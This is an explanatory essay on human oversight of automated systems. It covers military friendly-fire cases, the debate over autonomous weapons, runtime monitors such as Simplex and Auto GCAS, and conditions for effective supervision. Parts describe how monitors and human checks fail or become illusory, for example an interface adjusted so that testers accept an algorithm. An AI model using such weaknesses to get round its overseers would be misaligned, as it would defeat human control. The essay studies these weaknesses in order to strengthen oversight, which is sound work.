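The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude had settled the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching without answering and could have attacked from its true altitude. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

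Whether an automatic system would have done better depends partly on who was right. Even with perfectly accurate data, a computer would have destroyed the airliner if it had been set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came from that airfield, ignored warnings and approached within ten miles. If Crist was right, a rule that also required a descent might have spared the airliner. Rogers had also held fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's request, because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm a fighter. A system with a simpler rule might have fired about two minutes earlier.

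Removing the crew would therefore have prevented their mistake about the altitude, but the aircraft would still have been unidentified. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. He recommended that an officer confirm important reports before they reach the captain, and that the large screens show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Both changes would help people use the correct data that the machine already has.

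The US military was investigating its own ship and had no access to the airliner's flight recorder. There is more reason to doubt its judgment that Rogers acted reasonably than its reconstruction of the altitude, which is based on the ship's recorded data.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, the main error came from the machine. Patriot units were deployed to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. One battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. In a separate incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

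The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, found several causes. The IFF equipment worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links between the air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot defended.

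The units wrongly destroyed two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only those nine missiles and two aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements were errors. That matches the US Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18% for engagements that hit friendly forces. It was reasonable to trust the software on ordinary flights, but much more dangerous to trust it when it reported a missile. With only 11 engagements, the underlying error rate per engagement could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 50%.

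The operators had the authority to supervise the system, but many lacked the practice and independent evidence needed to question it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing which found that 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. This seems right, but giving operators a veto would have achieved little by itself. An operator who sees the icon of an incoming missile, gets no reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query and can't reach anyone else has no good reason to refuse to fire. The board also wanted better IFF equipment and safe return routes for aircraft, which would help whether a person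 or a computer decided to fire.

More caution could also have led to deaths. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If operators had paused to question each warning, they might have saved both aircraft but let a missile through, when commanders feared chemical warheads.

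### Lawfulness, responsibility and dignity

Supporters of "meaningful human control" want a person to make a real judgment about the use of force, not just give formal approval. Their case rests partly on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and it forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Deciding what is excessive takes more than recognising objects, because the answer depends on the attack's purpose and on who is nearby.

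Their argument from responsibility is that somebody must be answerable for an unlawful killing. If an operator confirmed the target, investigators know whose decision to examine. The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any soldier. On this view, the decision to kill should come from someone who can recognise the victim as a human being, and a machine can only match a person to a description.

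Davidovic thinks that removing the operator from the final decision makes no moral difference in itself. Suppose a soldier identifies a fighter who wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a base. The soldier could instead instruct a defence system to attack anyone who meets the same conditions. If the data are equally good, Davidovic sees no moral difference between the two cases and thinks the better one is whichever produces fewer errors.

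But the data often go out of date. A fighter may drop the launcher and surrender after the commander has set the conditions for an attack. A designer could add surrender to those conditions, but would also have to foresee wounded fighters, prisoners and children who pick up a weapon. A person who looks at the target just before the attack may notice something nobody foresaw. This is a strong reason to keep the late decision when the target is a human being and there is time to look, but a much weaker one when the target is an incoming missile.

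Davidovic also argues that human control can become an illusion during testing. Suppose an algorithm identifies targets better than people, but its testers wrongly reject correct suggestions when something that resembles a school bus is nearby. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen so that testers will accept the algorithm's judgment more often. They do, and test accuracy improves. But if a real school bus later appears, the operator may no longer be able to see it.

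Supporters of human control can accept this criticism and still ask for better control. Testers could include cases in which the algorithm is wrong and measure how often operators refuse to follow it. An interface that raised agreement whether the algorithm was right or wrong would fail this test.

### Should people decide before the battle?

Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, uses the example of a white van to defend control through design. Intelligence has linked a threat to such a van, but most white vans are harmless, so soldiers look at a van's movements, its timing and how unusual its behaviour is for the area. Santoro argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on an intuition that stress and fatigue may have distorted.

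Critics may object that every battle is different, so past data can't prepare a model for the next one. Santoro replies that humans under extreme time pressure also fail in new situations. Santoro wants commanders and designers to set the balance between missed threats and civilian deaths in line with military doctrine, the law and political accountability, because individual soldiers will not strike that balance consistently.

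Santoro would also extend responsibility to the people who design, buy and deploy the weapon. Military justice already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed sound procedures would therefore face different consequences from one who ignored a known failure. This answers part of the argument from responsibility, although it may be hard to prove years later which of many people was negligent.

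The Vincennes case supports Santoro's distrust of late human judgment, since tired and frightened people turned correct data into a false report. But the white van argument leaves out the option of waiting. A soldier who doesn't understand a new situation can hold fire, ask somebody or look from another angle, without having to classify the van better than a model would. Designers can make a system hold fire when it is uncertain, but this works only if the system detects its uncertainty, and the Patriot software evidently didn't flag that its target might be an aircraft.

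The monitors Santoro would keep might notice a drift in the pattern of engagements, which is useful if errors are frequent. In 2003, however, a monitor who looked only at engagements with friendly aircraft would have seen nothing unusual before the Tornado was lost, and only that one error before the F/A-18 was lost. Watching for a pattern can protect later victims of a deadly error, but it cannot protect the first.

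### Fast and massed attacks

Some attacks leave no time for a separate human decision about each target. If 20 missiles reach a ship within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge only six. Davidovic gives ship defence at superhuman speed as a case in which a human in the loop may work less well. If so, requiring human approval for each target would endanger the crew without making anyone safer.

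The best reply is the Patriot incidents, in which a mode designed for massed attacks was operating in a sky full of friendly aircraft, where its errors did far more harm than its designers had assumed. An enemy can also send decoys to make an automatic system waste missiles or fire at the wrong object. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest when an attack is too large or fast for people to handle, the area contains few friendly or civilian aircraft, and the system can reliably distinguish targets by their movement.

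People still have to decide when those conditions hold and switch the mode off when they don't. Aegis doctrines allow this in principle, because a commander can authorize automatic fire against one kind of threat without authorizing it against all. Making that decision, which may take minutes or hours, is a much better use of human judgment than approving individual shots during an attack.

### How long do people spend approving targets?

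Outside air defence, people often choose the time pressure themselves. The best-known figures, which are contested, concern Israel's campaign in Gaza. For +972 Magazine's *"Lavender"*, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked suspected members of armed groups. They said they approved a suggested target in about 20 seconds, mainly checking that the target was a man, although they believed about 10% of the system's suggestions were wrong.

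The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts must examine every target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of who checked each target, for how long and with what evidence.

If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each target but could catch only the most obvious errors. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. The officers worked this fast because of the number of targets the army wanted to process. Unlike an incoming missile, a suspected fighter at home does not require a decision within seconds, so the commanders could have lowered the number and given each decision more time.

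The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps also aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target, according to Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. This figure is calculated from the goal, so actual times may differ.

Approval time alone can't show whether a check is any good. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a target that a colleague has investigated for hours, but a reviewer who sees only the machine's summary may be unable to check the target properly even in ten minutes.

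### What the United States requires

US policy does not require a human in the loop for every use of force. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase can cover a commander who sets limits in advance as well as an operator who approves each shot.

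The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. It exempts some systems that defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Operators must also be able to understand the controls readily. Trouble understanding the controls was one of the difficulties on the Vincennes.

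Santoro thinks that control through design is compatible with this policy, but that in practice the directive has encouraged the military to rely on last-minute overrides. Its flexible wording lets commanders fit the form of control to the weapon, but also makes it hard for an outsider to tell when human judgment has become inadequate.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, states agreed in Geneva to start drafting international rules for lethal autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether the text becomes binding.

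The experts can start from a report with elements of a possible instrument, which they adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations meeting record. But *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The agreed mandate is instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

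Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, while the United States favoured voluntary rules. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days earlier, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

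UN guidance cited by JURIST defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Aegis would meet this definition when it fires automatically, but CODE would not while its operator confirms each target. Rules that covered only autonomous weapons would not have applied to the decision aboard the Vincennes, because people made it. They might also not cover a targeting system whose users approve its suggestions in seconds.

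The negotiators have used a broader phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the title of a paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). A rule based on this phrase could allow automatic defence against missiles while requiring more of people who select human targets. To be useful, the rules would have to specify what information the person needs, how much time they must have and whether they can refuse. Because the group works by consensus, a single government can block any of these requirements.

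## What should happen when there is no time for a human?

When a failure is too fast for anyone to stop, an automatic safeguard can act, or the system can enter a safe fallback state. People can also decide before the danger arises, as a ship's commander does when authorising automatic fire at missiles but not at aircraft.

In the fast version of the reactor example, overheating costs an average of 1,000 dollars an hour, and the engineer saves only 41 dollars of that because they act in time in just 5% of failures. A temperature switch that shuts the reactor down within a second and works in 95% of failures would save 950 dollars an hour. The engineer's response time would then matter only when the switch fails.

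A fallback state gives the engineer more time to act. For example, the reactor could stop taking in fresh chemicals when its temperature rises unexpectedly, and then stay below the danger point for an hour. The engineer still has to find the fault, but now has an hour instead of a few seconds. If this raises the chance of acting in time to 80%, the engineer again saves $648 an hour.

An early decision can remove the need for a fast response. If the engineer limits the amount of chemicals in the reactor, a runaway reaction may not produce enough heat to burst it.

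All three approaches depend on work done before the system starts. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid argues that the less directly people control a running system, the more evidence they need beforehand that it is safe. An automatic off switch must detect dangerous behaviour reliably and act quickly enough. Showing that a system can reach a state of minimum risk is harder, because the system has to keep operating safely after something has broken.

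### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor automatically watches a system in operation and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The best-known design, Simplex, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main controller maximizes the aircraft's performance, while a second one, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

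Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that the computer repeats continually:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

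The monitor has to look ahead because an accident can become inevitable before anything has visibly gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which currently break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

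Let x be the current state, u the proposed action, b the simple controller's action and R the set of recoverable states. F(x, u) is the state at the next check if the system carries out u. The switching rule is:

Action = u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise b

A system that starts in R stays there, because either the proposed action leads to another recoverable state or the simple controller takes over while the current state is still recoverable.

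For a car driving straight at a wall, a state is recoverable if:

Distance to the wall ≥ speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the car needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. At 43 metres from the wall, the complex controller can continue, because the car will still be 41 metres away at the next check. At 41 metres, continuing would leave only 39, so the simple controller brakes at once and the car stops a metre from the wall.

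The guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so a company can use a neural network as the controller, or replace it with a new version, without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues still warn against substituting a monitor for a reasonably safe main controller.

The difficult part is finding R. This takes one line of algebra for a car and a wall, but for a complicated machine the calculation may be impossible, or may produce a set so small that the simple controller keeps taking over needlessly. Engineers can instead have the computer simulate the simple controller's response at every check, which needs more computing power during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes current methods as different compromises between computing power and excessive caution.

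Abrupt switching can also wear out machinery or alarm passengers. Some monitors avoid this by choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one, so the car brakes gently at first and harder as it approaches the wall.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The guarantee holds only if the monitor's model and measurements are accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor still starts braking at 41 metres, so the car hits the wall at about 31 kilometres an hour. If the road is dry but the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 3 metres, the car hits the wall at about 16 kilometres an hour.

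A more cautious monitor allows for both errors at once. It lets the car continue only if the measured distance at the next check will be at least 53 metres (50 for braking and 3 for the sensor). The car is then safe in the worst case, but on a dry road with an accurate sensor it stops at least 13 metres short of the wall. In traffic, a car with this margin would often brake for obstacles that the complex controller was about to avoid.

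No margin helps if the sensors miss the obstacle completely. A second copy of the same vision software may not help either, because both copies can miss the same pedestrian. A monitor, like a supervisor, should not share the AI's errors. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor that are less likely to fail together.

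The monitor can also fail. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and assumes that the monitor and the simple controller run correctly. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that giving each component its own monitor is also not enough, because components interact. For example, a car may skid if it brakes hard during a sharp turn, even if each action would be safe alone.

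AI agents that work with software are harder to monitor in this way, because no formula like the one for stopping distance shows which of their actions people can still fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists runtime assurance and the ability to interrupt an agent among its ten principles for managing agents, but says that the practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity. A company could already use a limited version by letting an agent edit files that have a backup and automatically blocking it from deleting the backup.

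### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a runtime monitor since 2014. The pilot is the "complex controller" it protects against. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up immediately, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment when pulling up would still prevent a crash, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

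In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and ordered the student to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the average rate of descent, the three calls took about four seconds. The instructor did everything a remote supervisor could, but the student couldn't hear the calls. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

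Earlier systems mainly warned the pilot, which was not enough. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and false alarms make pilots trust the warnings less.

An automatic pull-up at the wrong moment is worse than a false warning, so the designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the mission, and their third was to prevent collisions. Researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what they would regard as interference. Based on these tests, the designers decided that an activation is acceptable if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have meant hitting the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system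 should rarely take control from someone who knows what they are doing.

This restraint matters because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do so. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) later found that Air Force F-16 pilots generally trusted it to an appropriate degree.

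*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably as of an earlier date. These numbers are impressive because a pilot who is unconscious close to the ground has little other chance of survival. Neither count includes needless activations or crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but that figure reflects a design goal based on past accidents. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

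Pilots initially insisted on being able to override the automatic manoeuvre at any time. According to the tester Mark Skoog, quoted in a document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, overriding it for 0.3 seconds could mean losing hundreds of feet of altitude. The version in service lets pilots interrupt the manoeuvre, but it is safer for them to make choices earlier. Before flying low, for instance, a pilot can select a mode with smaller safety margins, which causes fewer needless activations but offers less protection.

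### Two instructions over Überlingen

A safeguard that only advises people can fail when someone else is also advising them. Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. If two aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots carry out the manoeuvres.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators at BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the accident.

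| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
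| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Either plan could have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the manoeuvres TCAS had coordinated would have separated the aircraft. They collided because the crews followed different plans. The controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew, and the Tupolev's crew didn't consider that the Boeing's crew had probably received the opposite instruction.

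The controller had also noticed the danger too late. They were covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and didn't know that maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach the controller by telephone.

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether to obey TCAS or the controller. Their operations manual forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but its description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The investigators assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a similar conflict in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board missed each other by 35 feet after a controller contradicted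 TCAS. Under US rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but the international rules did not address it.

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This rule makes sense even if TCAS is sometimes wrong, because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, and that works only if both crews obey. Two pilots who get contradictory instructions seven seconds apart can't work out which source has better information, so the choice has to be made before they take off.

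Automatic safeguards can also conflict. Avoiding another aircraft may steer the plane into the ground, and avoiding the ground may steer it into a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even if the aircraft then enters the no-fly zone. Designers also have to set these priorities in advance.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

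A trading system can make thousands of decisions before a supervisor has understood the first. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital was using new software to send customers' orders to the stock market. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved the function that did this and never retested the code.

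While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and completed more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second, according to *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, or roughly 10 million a minute.

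Nobody could have approved those trades one by one, but Knight's staff had some time to notice that the whole process had gone wrong, and they failed to do so. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports that the firm ignored dozens of error messages before the orders began. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the system after 5 minutes would have prevented almost nine-tenths of them.

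An automatic limit could have compared the number of shares traded with the number customers had ordered and stopped trading when the first was much larger, without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Knight had no adequate controls to block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The SEC fined the firm 12 million dollars, and the law firm WilmerHale concluded that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally (*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*).

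Stock exchanges also have safeguards. They suspend trading in a share if its price leaves a set range, and US rules halt the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls by any of three set percentages. A halt gives people time to find out whether the fall reflects real news or a fault. But these safeguards respond to prices, so they may not stop a firm that is buying far too many shares at nearly normal prices, and the firm needs its own limit on how much it buys.

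### What if no state is safe?

Critics can object that many systems have no safe state to enter. A car can stop, but an aircraft that stops flying will crash, and a patient on a ventilator may die within minutes if the machine switches off.

Some of these systems can fall back on a simple activity instead of standing still. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aircraft that flies in circles and a spacecraft that stays in a safe orbit. They also distinguish controllers that only rescue a system from an emergency, like Auto GCAS, from ones that carry on with the rest of the task in a simpler and less efficient way. A ventilator whose AI adjusts the air supply could return to the last settings a clinician chose and sound an alarm.

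None of these fallbacks stays safe indefinitely. The aircraft runs out of fuel, and the patient's needs change until the old settings become harmful. A designer should ask how long a fallback stays safe and whether help can arrive within that time. If the old ventilator settings are safe for 20 minutes, they are a useful fallback in a hospital with a nurse on the ward, but not in a home an hour from the nearest clinic. McDermid notes that a ship may have to keep going for days to reach port, or stay where it is and wait for rescue.

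A fallback state can also be safe for the system but dangerous for others, as when stalled robotaxis blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. Stopping doesn't protect anyone when a car is in a tunnel during a fire, so the right fallback may depend on the surroundings.

The objection is strongest where every action could kill someone, as when an unidentified aircraft approaches a warship. A fallback state can't solve that problem, so the designers need much stronger evidence that the system's normal decisions are reliable. If they can't get it, their only remaining option is not to use the system in that situation.

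### What people still decide

People set the limits that the automatic safeguard enforces, which takes judgment as well as engineering knowledge. With a larger safety margin, Auto GCAS would pull up earlier, which might save an aircraft when its prediction is slightly wrong. But it would also interrupt more missions and might lead pilots to switch it off. The people who set the margin have to weigh these risks against each other, and they can take months to do it.

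People also authorise the safeguard to operate, and can restrict it to conditions in which it works. For example, Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or refuelling in the air, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause an accident. It must also stay inactive if a system it depends on has failed. With faulty navigation data, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

After an automatic stop, people have to deal with what the failure left behind. When Knight's orders stopped, the firm still held unwanted shares worth several billion dollars, and the computer that had just bought them by mistake was a poor choice to sell them. This work may be urgent, but people have minutes or hours to make decisions that nobody could have made while the computer was making 1,500 trades a second.

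Finally, somebody has to decide when the system may start again. Hobbs and colleagues call a safeguard "latched" if it keeps control until a separate condition, such as a human operator's approval, allows its release. Auto GCAS can't wait for approval because the only person on board may be unconscious, so it releases control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. A trading system or a chemical reactor can wait, and if it restarted by itself whenever its readings returned to normal, it could repeat the same failure several times before anyone found the cause. Requiring a person's approval prevents this, provided that the person has evidence that the fault is fixed and can refuse to restart the system even though it earns money only while it runs.

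## What makes supervision work in practice?

An engineer who has to approve a reactor's restart is no safeguard if the plant manager can restart it anyway. Nor is an engineer who can't tell whether the fault is fixed, is too tired to check, or cares only about getting production going again. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build a definition from conditions of this kind. A supervisor is effective if and only if they have all four of the following:

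- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what its actions lead to. The instructor who ordered an unconscious F-16 pilot to pull up lacked it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. Patriot crews who saw the icon of a missile and could reach nobody else had too little.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
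- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk and give due weight to other interests. An engineer whose managers criticise every needless shutdown may come to want something else.

Sterz and colleagues reached this definition by argument rather than measurement, and they don't specify how fully each condition must be met. The definition is mainly useful for choosing a remedy. For example, the Tempe safety driver's phone use could count as a failure of self-control or of intentions. Shorter shifts would help a driver who could no longer sustain attention, but not one who preferred to use the phone.

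Gaube and colleagues break the supervisor's task down further. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the supervisor detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if the supervisor is capable of acting and a workable action exists at that moment. Capability includes willingness as well as authority and skill, so it overlaps with what Sterz and colleagues call intentions.

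### A worked case: automated insulin delivery

Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to devices that control blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the background supply of insulin. The user still enters meals and confirms the mealtime doses. Too much insulin can cause seizures or unconsciousness, and too little can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The supervisor is usually the patient, or a parent or school nurse if the patient is a child.

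Suppose the sensor reads too high, so the pump delivers too much insulin. The table applies the five preconditions to this failure.

| Precondition | What helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | The patient can prick a finger and test the blood directly | The display, the trend arrow and the alarm all rely on the faulty sensor |
| The supervisor detects it | Shakiness and sweating are warning signs | The patient is asleep |
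| The supervisor interprets it correctly | Training links symptoms to low blood sugar | The patient trusts the normal reading on the display |
| The supervisor is capable of acting | The patient may override the device at any time | Low blood sugar causes confusion |
| A workable action exists | The patient can suspend the pump and eat sugar | Suspending the pump doesn't remove insulin already in the body |

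The failure can disable its supervisor, because the patient becomes less able to think as the danger grows. A second person or an independent sensor might solve this, but a louder alarm doesn't. The table also shows that a stop button may not be enough, because the patient has to reverse the harm as well as stop the pump.

Clinicians and the manufacturer also supervise the device, but more slowly. Clinicians typically review the stored data every three months and adjust the settings, while the manufacturer looks for recurring errors across many patients. Gaube and colleagues describe where supervision could fail but do not measure how often it fails.

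### Power that works when the supervisor needs it

A stop button gives a supervisor no power if it is disconnected, and neither does a right to object if managers routinely ignore it. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. People may not notice how little power they have. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected their willingness.

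An employer therefore has to test the override under realistic conditions and count the machine's own delay. Suppose a robot arm moves at 2 metres per second towards a worker 1.5 metres away, and keeps moving at that speed for 0.3 seconds after somebody presses the stop button. The supervisor has 0.45 seconds to press it. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second with the same delay, the supervisor has 1.2 seconds. Letting the supervisor slow the arm when a person comes near may achieve more than a better button.

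Supervisors also need options between letting a system run and stopping it. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control case, a controller can change a route the software recommends, check it with the pilot, or switch off one function and keep the others. Many control centres also have a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft, so a controller can reject the main system without leaving the aircraft unguided.

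### Alerts, uncertainty and independent evidence

Alerts can help supervisors notice information they would otherwise overlook, but only if the alerts are reliable enough. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below roughly 70%.

This standard is hard to meet when failures are rare. Suppose a reactor overheats once every 10,000 hours, and its alarm catches 95% of these failures but also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 hours. Only about one alarm in 12 is then genuine, and an engineer who has rushed to 11 false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one.

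An alert can also direct a person's eyes without making them act. Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits. Cameras that track gaze would not have detected a problem. The drivers had seen the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

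In at least one driving experiment, supervision worked better when the system showed how uncertain it was. Helldin and colleagues (2013) put 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow and gave half of them a continuous display of how well the car could cope. These drivers took over faster when necessary, although they spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the car less. Unlike a sudden takeover request, the display gave them a reason to prepare before the car reached its limit. It could do so only because falling snow makes the difficulty visible in advance, so it would not have warned them if the car had confidently misread an object.

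Software can also use its uncertainty to decide when to involve a person. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The software acts on the answer if the set has only one, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set.

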